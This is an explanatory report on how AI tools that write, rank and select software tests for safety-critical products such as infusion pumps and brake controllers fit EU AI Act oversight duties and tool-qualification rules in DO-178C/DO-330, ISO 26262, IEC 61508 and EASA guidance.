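# Human oversight, explanation and accountability when AI tools test safety-critical software

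## Software testing for safety and the tools that now automate it

Software testing is the practice of running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its behavior with what it should do. In most software, a missed defect wastes money or frustrates users. In a braking controller, a flight computer or an infusion pump, it can injure someone, and standards prescribe how thoroughly the makers of these products must test them. Some machine-learning tools now write tests and others choose which existing tests to run, so part of the evidence for a product's safety comes from a statistical model. The main questions for human oversight are who checks the tools' output, what reasons that person is shown, and who is accountable when a defect is missed.

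### Test cases, oracles and coverage

A test case consists of an input, the conditions under which it runs, and the expected result. The test oracle determines whether the observed result is correct. It is usually a single expected value or an assertion, which is a line of test code that makes the test fail unless a stated condition holds. *AI-driven tools in modern software quality assurance* (Pysmennyi, Kyslyi and Kleshch, 2025) describes a typical code-level test as a prefix, which sets up the data and environment, and an oracle, which checks the result. A test with a correct prefix will still run if its oracle is wrong.

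An infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, might have this requirement: while the pump is infusing, it shall sound an alarm if there is air in the line or the pressure is too high. In requirements-based testing, the tester derives test cases from that sentence and ignores how the code works inside. One test case would check that the alarm sounds when the pump is infusing with air in the line and normal pressure. Orimoloye and Reza (2026) point out in *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* that deriving tests this early also exposes ambiguous requirements before they turn into defects. The larger benefit for safety is that the expected result comes from the requirement rather than the program. If the tester copied it from the program's own output, the test would pass even if that output were wrong.

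Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Engineers use it partly because they lack a better measure. In *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide to aviation software, Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) observed that nobody had managed to define objective test measures of software quality, and that the statistical methods that work for physical devices do not work for software.

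Statement coverage, the weakest measure, requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage requires every decision (a whole true-or-false expression, such as the one after an *if*) to come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires each condition within a decision to take both values and to change the outcome on its own while the other conditions stay fixed.

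The pump's alarm decision has three conditions: *infusing and (air or high pressure)*. Trying every combination would take eight tests. Four are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Infusing | Air in line | Pressure too high | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | alarm |
| 2 | false | true | false | no alarm |
| 3 | true | false | false | no alarm |
| 4 | true | false | true | alarm |

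Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pump is infusing, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 isolate the air detector in the same way, and tests 3 and 4 isolate the pressure sensor.

Now suppose the programmer typed *and* where the requirement has *or*, so that the alarm sounds only when there is air in the line and the pressure is high as well. A lazier pair of tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, gives every condition and the whole decision both values, and both tests pass. Tests 1 and 4 in the table fail and expose the slip. (Measured on the faulty code, MC/DC calls for a slightly different set of four, and two of those fail as well.)

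Standards require more testing for software whose failure would be more dangerous. They assign the software a grade, or integrity level, that sets the amount of testing. In aviation, DO-178C and its predecessor DO-178B use levels from A, the strictest, to E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. MC/DC is an objective only for level A, which covers software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Hayhurst and colleagues explain that a safety assessment of the whole system determines the level, so the programmers do not choose it. The automotive standard ISO 26262 uses ASIL A to D, with D the strictest, and the general industrial standard IEC 61508 uses SIL 1 to 4. Both highly recommend MC/DC at their strictest grade.

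The four pump tests would still reach full MC/DC if all their assertions were deleted, because coverage records which code ran, not whether the tests verified the result. Mutation testing checks whether tests detect defects. A tool plants small artificial defects in the code, such as changing an *or* to an *and*, and reruns the tests against each altered copy, or mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed the mutant. A surviving mutant points to a missing test or a weak oracle, unless the change makes no difference to the program's behaviour. The method has long required a lot of computation because a program can yield a very large number of mutants.

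Tests are still needed after the first release. Regression testing means rerunning existing tests after a change to check that it hasn't broken anything. Many teams now do this automatically and often, a practice called continuous integration. With a large body of code, rerunning every test can occupy many servers for hours or even days (Pan, Bagherzadeh and colleagues, 2021, *Test Case Selection and Prioritization Using Machine Learning*). Teams therefore look for ways to run fewer tests, or to run the most useful ones first.

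### What the tools do

AI tools have three uses here: generating new tests, ranking existing ones, and selecting which of them to run.

To generate a test, an engineer gives a language model the requirement, the code or both, often with supporting documents. The model has been trained on a large amount of text and code to predict what comes next, and it continues the input with the text of a test. In a simple example from Orimoloye and Reza, a tool takes the requirement that a system shall display an error message when a user enters an invalid phone number, and extracts an actor, a precondition, an action and an expected result. Older tools did this with hand-written grammatical rules and failed when the phrasing varied, but language models handle such variation far better. Some designs add a feedback loop. In one described by Pysmennyi and colleagues, a second language model evaluates each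 test case and returns a list of errors for the generating model to correct.

They also distinguish executable test cases, which run without manual changes, from valid ones, which produce the expected behaviour when run on a working system. They cite research in which 70 to 90 percent of model-written test cases were executable, depending on the product. Validity is harder to achieve, because predicting plausible text does not tie the expected result to the requirement. Orimoloye and Reza use the usual term, hallucination, for a generated test that reads fluently but contradicts its source. They compared 26 studies on six criteria, including hallucination control and traceability (the recorded link from a test back to its requirement), and found no approach that satisfied all six.

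A ranking model works on existing tests. It uses data that a project can easily collect about each test: how often the test has failed, which code it covers, how complex that code is, and sometimes the words in the test or the change. The model learns from past records which patterns are associated with failure. After a new change, it scores every test and sorts the list. Pan and colleagues, who reviewed 29 studies from 2006 to 2020, describe a variant based on reinforcement learning, in which a program replays old test logs and the model receives the highest reward for placing failing tests first. They also found that most of the available datasets contain very few failures, which makes them poorly suited to judging whether such a model works.

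Selection can be as simple as running the top few percent of the ranked tests and skipping the rest. This is a small technical step, but it can leave a failure undetected, whereas ranking alone only changes when the failure is found.

### Two ways to do harm

An AI testing tool can do harm by producing a faulty test, which gives false confidence, or by leaving out a test that would have exposed a defect. It cannot introduce a defect itself, because it does not change the product.

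Suppose an engineer asks a language model to write tests for the pump code that mistakenly uses *and* instead of *or*. The model may well follow the code and write a test that expects no alarm when the pump is infusing with air in the line and normal pressure. This test passes and adds to coverage. It also improves the mutation score, because it fails when the mutation tool changes the *and* to the correct *or*, and the tool counts that failure as a kill. The test contradicts the requirement, but none of these measurements involves the requirement.

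Some tools deliberately base tests on what the software already does. Pysmennyi and colleagues describe a tool from Meta that records the values functions receive and return while an application runs, then turns the recordings into tests. They consider it an advantage that such a tool can write a test when nobody knows the right answer. This is reasonable for regression testing, which aims to detect changes, but any defect present during the recording becomes the expected result. In their experiments on e-commerce software, language models tended to "correct" deliberately altered test cases so that they matched the expected results. E-commerce software is very different from the software in a pump, but this kind of error would be unwelcome in both.

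A faulty test can also reject correct behaviour. This is mostly a nuisance, because somebody investigates the failure. It becomes dangerous only if the investigator trusts the test and changes correct code to make it pass.

In the case of the missing test, the pump maker might already have the correct test for air in the line, but a selection model gives it a low score because it has passed every run for three years. If a programmer then introduced a defect while editing the alarm code, the test would not run and the defect would ship. The patient would face the same danger if the team had relied on a generator that never wrote the test.

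In both cases, the test report looks healthy. It shows "400 passed, 0 failed" whether every test is sound, one of the 400 has the wrong expected value, or an important test never ran. Everybody was hoping for that result, so nobody has much reason to investigate. Reviewers have to look beyond the report to tell these situations apart. They can catch a faulty test by reading it against the requirement, but to find a missing test they have to start from the requirements or from a list of what the tool skipped.

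### Oversight, explicability and accountability

People who discuss controlling such tools call for oversight, explicability and accountability, and often treat the three as one. Oversight means that a person watches what the tool does and can change it. The person may be in the loop, where nothing takes effect until they act, or on the loop, where the output takes effect unless they intervene. Explicability means that someone can explain the tool's decision to the person who must answer for it. Accountability means that a named person or organisation must justify the decision and bear the consequences.

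A team can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Suppose the pump maker's selection tool records a reason for every test it skips, such as no failure in 200 runs or no link to the changed files. Its decisions are explicable, but if nobody reads the list before release, there is no oversight. And if the test manager and the tools group each thought the other had approved the skipping rule, nobody was accountable for an injury that followed. Conversely, a manager can sign for every release, and so be fully accountable, with no way to find out why a test did not run.

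The term "explicability" became common in European AI policy through the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which list it among their ethical principles. An expert group set up by the European Commission published the guidelines in 2019. Strandberg, Frasheri and Enoiu (2021) brought the term into the testing literature indirectly, in *Ethical AI-Powered Regression Test Selection*. They credit the idea to a survey of AI ethics guidelines by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, where it falls under transparency, and cite the Commission's group for human oversight and stakeholder participation.

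### How far the tools are in use

AI assistance is routine in software work generally, but appears to be less common in testing. *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025) cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 84 percent of respondents used or planned to use AI tools and 51 percent of professional developers used them daily, mainly for coding and related work. *Generative AI in Software Testing* (Dasanayake, Mohanani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 64 people involved in testing, conducted in May and June 2025. A quarter used generative AI in testing regularly, another 28 percent had experimented with it, and nearly all the rest had not tried it but were interested. When asked to pick three risks, 67 percent chose incorrect results or assertions, the most common choice. That share was 74 percent among those who had used the tools and 60 percent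 among those who had not. The sample was small, recruited through professional networks and LinkedIn, and not limited to people doing safety-critical work.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for safety-critical firms. The available evidence comes from interviews, which do not entirely agree. In *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior experts at four companies that build embedded software, which runs inside a machine. At a communications company, generating test cases was "used a lot", and a small energy-control company called its custom agents for unit testing (tests of one small piece of code) a strong addition. The experts still wanted engineers to keep control and validate the output.

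In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) found less use of generated tests. They interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies, some of them under safety regulation, and rated each company by the most advanced AI practice it used in production. For seven companies this was AI assistants, for four it was agents confined to specific tasks such as code review or log analysis, and for one it was several agents working together. Test generation appeared only in experiments. The difference may be partly due to what the companies make, since embedded software is not always safety-critical and Sun and Staron do not link the heavy use of generated tests to a safety-rated product. Both groups of researchers also sought out people already working with AI, so the typical safety-critical firm has probably adopted less AI than either study suggests.

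The automotive literature supports the more cautious view of these tools. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025), which covers around 60 works, describes an industry "beginning the adoption" of generative tools, mainly for writing code. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that the use of such tools to test self-driving systems is "still in its early stages" and that most questions about their effectiveness remain open.

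Safety-regulated firms sometimes cannot adopt tools that are already capable of the work. At one such company, studied by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues, a set of agents could break down malfunction scenarios, assess their severity and draw up a table of requirements. The system stayed experimental because safety-related use required documented limits on its behaviour, and nobody could supply them when its output varied from run to run. A participant explained that anyone who wants to use a tool on safety-related work must first know its bugs and weaknesses. The standards' formal procedure for this is tool qualification, which requires documented evidence that a team can rely on a tool for a stated use without checking its output.

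## Finding the rules that apply to an AI testing tool

In the European Union, no AI-specific rule in force in October 2026 clearly requires human oversight or explanation of a tool that tests a product but is not shipped as part of it. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closest. It entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages, but its oversight rules cover only "high-risk" systems, and a test generator is probably not one. Standards bodies and the EU's aviation regulator address AI in development work more directly, but so far they have published only guidance or draft text on it.

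Article 4 of the Act does impose one modest duty, whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Companies that supply AI systems or use them at work must take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate them. The duty has applied since February 2025, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened it in July 2026. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. The new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not oblige them "to guarantee any specific level". A pump maker could probably comply by training its testers to spot expected results that the tool has invented, and would not have to make anyone review the tests.

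The Act covers a testing tool only if it is an AI system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations. Language models that write tests and trained models that rank them fit this definition. A script that sorts tests by the date of their last failure probably does not, because it only follows a fixed rule.

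### Is a test generator a high-risk system?

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to, under Article 6(1), or because its use is listed in Annex III. Article 6(1) is the relevant test for an infusion pump, and it has two conditions. First, the provider intends the system to be a "safety component" of a product covered by one of the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or the system is itself such a product. Second, the product needs a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks it against the law before it goes on sale. Infusion pumps are medical devices and normally need one. A test generator has no medical purpose of its own, so the open question is whether it is a safety component of the pump.

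Under Article 3(14), a safety component has to be a component of either a product or an AI system. It must also perform a safety function, or be something that would put people or property in danger if it failed or malfunctioned. Since July 2026, fulfilling a safety function has meant that the component's intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

The argument for leaving the generator out is that it is not a "component" of the pump, because it runs on the pump maker's computers and no part of it goes into the pump. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) supports this reading, since it describes a safety component as an AI system that "is, or is intended to be, part of a product" covered by the listed laws.

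Article 6(1) applies whether or not the supplier markets the AI system separately from the product, and the Commission gives add-ons and remote services as examples of systems that may be high-risk. A cloud service that monitors bedside pumps for faults could therefore count as a component even though it runs elsewhere, whereas one that writes tests during development plays no part in the pump's operation.

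The European Commission acknowledges that its draft guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft did not appear until 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and a final version is expected by the end of the year, according to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026). None of the draft's examples of AI in regulated products is a tool for testing the product during development.

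### What the oversight articles would require

If the generator were high-risk, the Act would impose duties on both its supplier (the "provider") and the pump maker using it (the "deployer"). A pump maker that builds its own generator is both, because supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service.

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must state the system's expected accuracy and the known circumstances in which it could create risks. For a test generator, stating accuracy might mean reporting how often its expected results contradict the requirement being tested. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what information the system can give to explain its output, but Article 13 does not require a separate explanation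 for every test.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. The Act singles out systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, which fairly describes a generator whose tests await approval.

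However, Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. For other systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. A person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, might therefore be enough.

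Under Article 26, which covers deployers, the pump maker would have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It would also have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. Testers need that authority so that they can reject a faulty test when they spot one.

None of these duties applies yet. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those classified through a product. In its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law), the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national assessment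 arrangements.

Even then, these articles will not apply directly to many products. High-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and pressure equipment, must meet all the requirements except any that the Commission relaxes because the product's own law gives equal protection. Section B includes cars, trains, marine equipment, drones and, since the Omnibus, products under the 2023 Machinery Regulation. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to high-risk AI in these products, and Articles 13, 14 and 26 are not among them. Any equivalent duty for AI in a braking controller would have to come from vehicle law.

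### Where that reading could fail

The Omnibus was meant to narrow the definition of a safety component, but it also introduced an uncertainty. The new Article 6(1a) excludes AI systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects of" several activities, including quality control. Software testing is a form of quality control, so a vendor might hope to rely on this exclusion. It would not cover testing the pump, because checking that an alarm sounds when there is air in the line is plainly related to safety.

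Under Article 6(1b), AI systems "the failure or malfunctioning of which would endanger health and safety" do qualify as safety components. This wording refers to AI systems in general, without repeating that they must be part of a product. A regulator could argue that the generator's malfunction endangered the patient because it wrote a faulty test that hid a defect, and the defect silenced the alarm. This argument has some support in the draft guidelines, where the European Commission counts false negatives as malfunctions and treats preventing a protective response as a form of endangerment. A selection tool that skips the only test able to expose a defect has arguably produced a false negative.

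The Act is probably still best read as not covering the tool. Article 6(1b) begins with "Notwithstanding paragraph 1a", which suggests that it limits the exclusion rather than replacing the definition. Article 6(1) still requires a safety component "of a product". In recital 7, lawmakers explained that they amended the definition because the old one risked classifying too many systems as high-risk. The Commission's examples also involve more direct harm, such as a lift door closing on someone or a lane-assistance system steering into a collision. A faulty test can injure someone only if the product has a defect that every other check misses. However, nobody can be sure how a court would rule, and the relevant rules do not apply until August 2028.

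A change of use is a more obvious risk. Suppose the pump maker put the generator's model inside the pump to devise self-checks at start-up, and the pump would not run if one failed. One of the Commission's examples of a safety function is preventing a system from starting after abnormal behaviour. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, even if the original was a general-purpose system.

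Advertising can also count against a vendor, because the Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from sales material. The European Commission warns that a clause excluding high-risk uses is not enough if the rest of the provider's presentation promotes them. A vendor that advertises its test generator as a safeguard against patient injury will find it harder to deny that the tool has a safety function.

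Annex III also covers AI safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply. A tool that tests grid-control software before release probably falls outside this entry too, because it does not help to operate the grid.

A testing tool could more easily fall under the employment entry by accident. That entry covers systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks based on their individual behaviour. If a company set up its testing tool to score engineers for their appraisals on the faulty tests they caught, the tool could be high-risk for reasons unrelated to the pump.

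### When the product itself contains high-risk AI

The Act can also affect a testing tool indirectly. If the pump contains a high-risk AI model that adjusts the dose, the model's provider has testing duties that still apply when it uses an AI tool to do the work. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 17 requires documented test procedures and an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. Annex IV calls for test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed, but nobody has to review each generated test.

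The tool's vendor may have duties too. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools "used or integrated in" that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Whether a test generator is used "in" the system it tests is debatable, although recital 88 of the Act mentions model testing and evaluation among the purposes of suppliers' tools. Tools made publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

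Article 2(8) exempts testing and development activity "regarding AI systems or AI models" before their release, but it does not exempt a finished AI tool that a company uses to test conventional software.

### International standards on AI and functional safety

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on a system responding correctly to its inputs, as the pump's alarm must. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in such systems, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in January 2024. It gives guidance and sets no requirements. Unlike the AI Act, it expressly includes AI that engineers use only to design and develop a safety function. It sorts uses of AI into levels:

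| Usage level | Role of the AI | Automated decisions possible? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Runs inside the safety-related system | Yes |
| A2 | Runs inside the safety-related system, for example for diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Used only during development | Yes |
| B2 | Used only during development | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Not a criterion |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | Not a criterion |

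A testing tool that does not ship with the product belongs at level B. Choosing between B1 and B2 is harder because the distinction concerns decisions in the function under development, so it fits a tool that writes product code better than one that writes tests. By analogy, a test generator would be B2 if an engineer must approve its tests, and a selection tool that skips tests on its own would be B1.

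The report combines the usage level with a class for the technology. Class I is AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. Class II is AI that needs other known methods in addition to those standards, and Class III is AI for which no adequate set of methods is known. A large language model would be hard to place in Class I. The classification helps a team judge how much extra evidence it needs, but it does not specify who must review a generated test.

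A successor in several parts, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. According to the *New Work Item Proposal* published by BSI, the British standards body, the scope of Part 2, which will contain guidance, includes using AI to "design, develop and verify safety-related functions". Verification includes testing, so the scope covers AI testing tools. However, the proposal's statement of purpose is almost entirely about AI inside safety functions, so the guidance on verification may be brief.

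A joint group of AI and functional-safety specialists is writing the series. Part 3 will contain worked examples. ISO/IEC closed voting on its committee draft on 11 April 2026, and drafts at that stage can still change considerably. The published series will be voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made the most direct statement about AI tools. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators in September 2026, discusses tools used by organisations that hold an aviation approval. It proposes that tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification". Under the proposal, an organisation that relies on a tool's output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level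 that matches the risk. The paper is not binding, but aviation already has a tool-qualification standard, DO-330, built on a similar principle.

A company could therefore either check the tool's output or produce evidence that the tool is reliable. Checking a generated test means comparing it with the requirement, not just seeing it pass.

A selection tool is harder to check because it decides which tests to skip. The only way to be certain whether a skipped test would have failed is to run it, which removes the saving. Under EASA's principle, a company that relied on such a tool to skip safety tests would presumably have to qualify it. If the tool only reordered the tests and the company still ran them all, there would be much less to verify.

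The paper also warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". EASA wants people to have a clear and workable role, with training, defined responsibility and the ability to override the system. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions. These points concern AI-based systems in general, but they apply equally to an engineer who has to approve several hundred generated tests before a deadline.

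EASA's formal rulemaking is at an earlier stage. In November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* says the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2). The proposal includes supervised and unsupervised machine learning but leaves generative AI for later, so it would not yet cover a language model that writes tests. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation, but the recent documents it listed in September did not include that proposal.

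EASA also publishes guidance on AI in a concept paper. EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed third issue until 12 August 2026. The proposal mainly covers AI in aviation operations. It would extend the guidance to Level 3, advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning, the technique behind some of the test-ranking models that Pan and colleagues reviewed.

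The table sets out the position in early October 2026.

| Document | Binding? | Applies to test tools? | What it asks of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Yes, since February 2025 | Yes | Employers support the AI literacy of staff who use the tool |
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Yes, but only from December 2027 or August 2028 | Probably not | Competent people understand, monitor and can override the system |
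| AI Act, Articles 9 and 17 and Annex IV | Yes, from the same dates | Indirectly, if the product contains high-risk AI | Managers document test procedures and responsibilities; responsible people sign test reports |
| Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI | No; final version expected by the end of 2026 | No example of one among regulated products | No separate duties |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No; published guidance | Yes, at usage level B | No fixed role for reviewers |
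| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | No; in preparation | Yes, according to the scope of Part 2 | Not settled |
| EASA's September 2026 conference paper | No | Yes, if an approved aviation organisation uses them | Verify the output independently or qualify the tool |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | No; proposal | Not to language-model tools at present | Follow human-factors guidance for AI that assists or works with people |
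| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | No; comments closed in August 2026 | Not its main subject | Extends the guidance to AI with little or no live supervision |

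## Classifying the tool by the harm its errors could do

EASA's choice between verifying a tool's output and qualifying the tool is one that safety standards have long applied to compilers, code checkers and test tools. A language model that writes tests goes through the same procedures. ISO/IEC TR 5469 sorts AI by its role, whereas these older procedures mostly start from the damage a tool's error could do. Some also consider whether anybody would notice the error. The result determines whether a team can use the tool as it is or must first produce evidence that it works.

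The team that uses the tool is responsible for that evidence, even if it bought the tool from someone else. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) explains that a qualification holds only for a specific application. Vendors can help by supplying a qualification kit, which may include the tool's requirements, user instructions and test reports. But a kit prepared for one project isn't enough to show that a brake maker can rely on the same tool.

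### Aviation: DO-178C and DO-330

Section 12.2 of DO-178C covers when an aviation company must qualify a tool, and DO-330 covers how. According to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for avionics, a company must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to meet a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies the output. Engineers can review a test generator's output just as they would review a colleague's tests. This includes the tests described in *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017), which a tool derives by mathematical proof.

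If nobody verifies the tool's output, the company needs to qualify the tool at one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. The TQL depends on the software level and on which of three criteria the tool meets. The mapping below follows the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

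| Criterion | What an error in the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put a defect into the airborne software, because the tool's output becomes part of it | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2 | Miss a defect, when the company also relies on the tool to drop or reduce some other process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3 | Miss a defect, when the company relies on the tool only for the task it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

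A test generator normally falls under criterion 3. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) gives the example of a tool that turns test cases into test procedures, the detailed steps for running them. The company can claim certification credit, meaning that the regulator accepts the work as done, only for the correctness of the procedures. Pothon's tool has an easier job than a language model that works from the requirement, because the test case already contains the expected result, which the model has to supply itself.

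Criterion 2 would apply if the company claimed more, for example that the generated tests were thorough enough to make source code review unnecessary. DO-178C relies on several layers of verification so that one can catch what another misses, and Pothon compares this kind of claim to removing a layer. The tool would then need TQL-4 at levels A and B.

TQL-5 mainly requires testing the tool from the outside. The user writes down what the tool must do on the project and shows that it does so in the environment where it will run. TQL-4 also requires a description of everything the tool can do, more detail about its architecture, and verification that it meets its requirements. A company that cannot get this information may still qualify the tool at TQL-5 if it gives up the extra credit that TQL-4 allows.

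### Cars: ISO 26262

Clause 11 of ISO 26262-8 uses two ratings. The first is tool impact. As Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* explains, a company may choose TI1 only if it can argue that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce an error into the product nor fail to detect one. Every other tool is TI2. (Some web pages list a TI3, which does not exist.)

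The other rating, tool error detection, reflects the company's confidence that it would prevent or detect the malfunction and the wrong output. Together they give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| Tool impact | TD1: high confidence | TD2: medium confidence | TD3: all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The names are slightly misleading, because a tool at TCL1 needs the least evidence. Tools at TCL2 and TCL3 must be qualified, but a tool at TCL1 need not be. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification* points out that TD3 covers everything that is neither high nor medium, although it is often described as "low" confidence. TD3 is therefore the safe choice for a company that has not worked out how it would catch the tool's errors.

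*IEC 61508 – Why Tool Qualification* (EL-Sayed, 2024) lists the four methods for qualifying a tool under ISO 26262: confidence from past use, validation of the tool, evaluation of how its makers developed it, and development according to a safety standard. How strongly ISO 26262 recommends each method depends on the tool confidence level (TCL) and the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL).

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes how researchers qualified an existing verification tool through validation, by running it on a set of test problems. They considered a subset of the possible cases sufficient because the aim was to show that the tool was accurate rather than to cover every case.

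Before language models came into use, *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) warned that other means would rarely detect errors in the tools used to train and test neural networks, so several complex tools might end up at TCL2 or TCL3. Its example of evidence for a TCL2 tool included thousands of installations, extensive unit tests and a separately developed set of validation tests.

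### Industry and rail: IEC 61508 and EN 50716

IEC 61508-3 sorts tools into three classes by what their errors could do to the product:

- **T1** tools produce nothing that can contribute to the safety-related program, such as a text editor.
- **T2** tools help to test or verify the program. An error in one can hide a defect but cannot directly create one. EL-Sayed's examples include a coverage measurement tool and a generator of test harnesses, the code that runs tests.
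- **T3** tools produce output that can contribute to the program, as a compiler does.

A test generator is a T2 tool. It needs a specification of its behaviour and any limits on its use, according to AbsInt, which sells code-analysis tools. Only a T3 tool must come with evidence that it meets its specification.

The rail industry uses the same classes. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), better known as EN 50716, replaced the rail software standards EN 50128 and EN 50657 and covers tools in clause 6.7. According to QA Systems' *From EN 50128 to EN 50716*, a company must justify its choice of T2 and T3 tools for software at SIL 1 to 4.

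EL-Sayed criticises the current edition of IEC 61508 for not scaling the requirements for T2 and T3 tools to the SIL. The same requirements can therefore apply to a tool whether it is used on a SIL 1 conveyor or a SIL 3 press. The third edition is likely to change this, but it was still awaiting formal approval in June 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a page from Albania's standards body, DPS. In the draft that EL-Sayed describes, the required confidence in a tool depends on the tool's impact, the safety impact of its use, and how its errors would be detected. The detection rating is TD1 if checks on the tool's direct input or output would reveal the errors, TD2 if checks on data derived from them would, and TD3 if neither kind of check is in place.

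### A brake test generator, with and without review

Suppose a brake controller must command full pressure within 150 milliseconds of an emergency-stop signal. The programmer misreads the requirement and allows 250 milliseconds. A language model reads the code and writes a unit test that also allows 250 milliseconds. An engineer who compares the test with the requirement will see the wrong number. If nobody compares them, the test will pass even though the brake responds too slowly.

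Such a controller could be in an aircraft's landing gear, a car or a train. The table assumes software at the strictest grade.

| Standard | An engineer checks every test | Nobody reviews the tests |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C and DO-330, level A | No qualification needed | TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the company also drops another check |
| ISO 26262, ASIL D | TI2 and TD1, giving TCL1 | TI2 and TD3, giving TCL3 |
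| IEC 61508 (current edition) and EN 50716 | T2 | T2 |
| IEC 61508, draft third edition | Confidence level 1 of 4 | Confidence level 3 of 4 |

In the automotive case, the tool's impact is TI2 whether or not anybody reads the test, because the tool's error can hide a slow brake. Review affects the chance of catching that error. The company might still argue for TD2 and TCL2 without review, for example by showing that later tests of the whole braking system would probably expose the delay. It would need evidence that those tests measured the response time against the original requirement.

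Dropping the review of the tests does not change the tool's T2 rating, because the rating describes only what kind of error the tool can make. Dropping it still matters under IEC 61508 and EN 50716, because the company loses its best argument for choosing the tool and needs another way to control the tool's errors. But an auditor who sees only "T2" on a form cannot tell whether anybody read the tests.

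At level 1, the draft third edition highly recommends only a plan for using the tool, its classification and user documentation. By level 3, it also highly recommends an assessment of the tool in its working context, configuration control, management of known problems, and evidence that the tool's developers specified and verified it.

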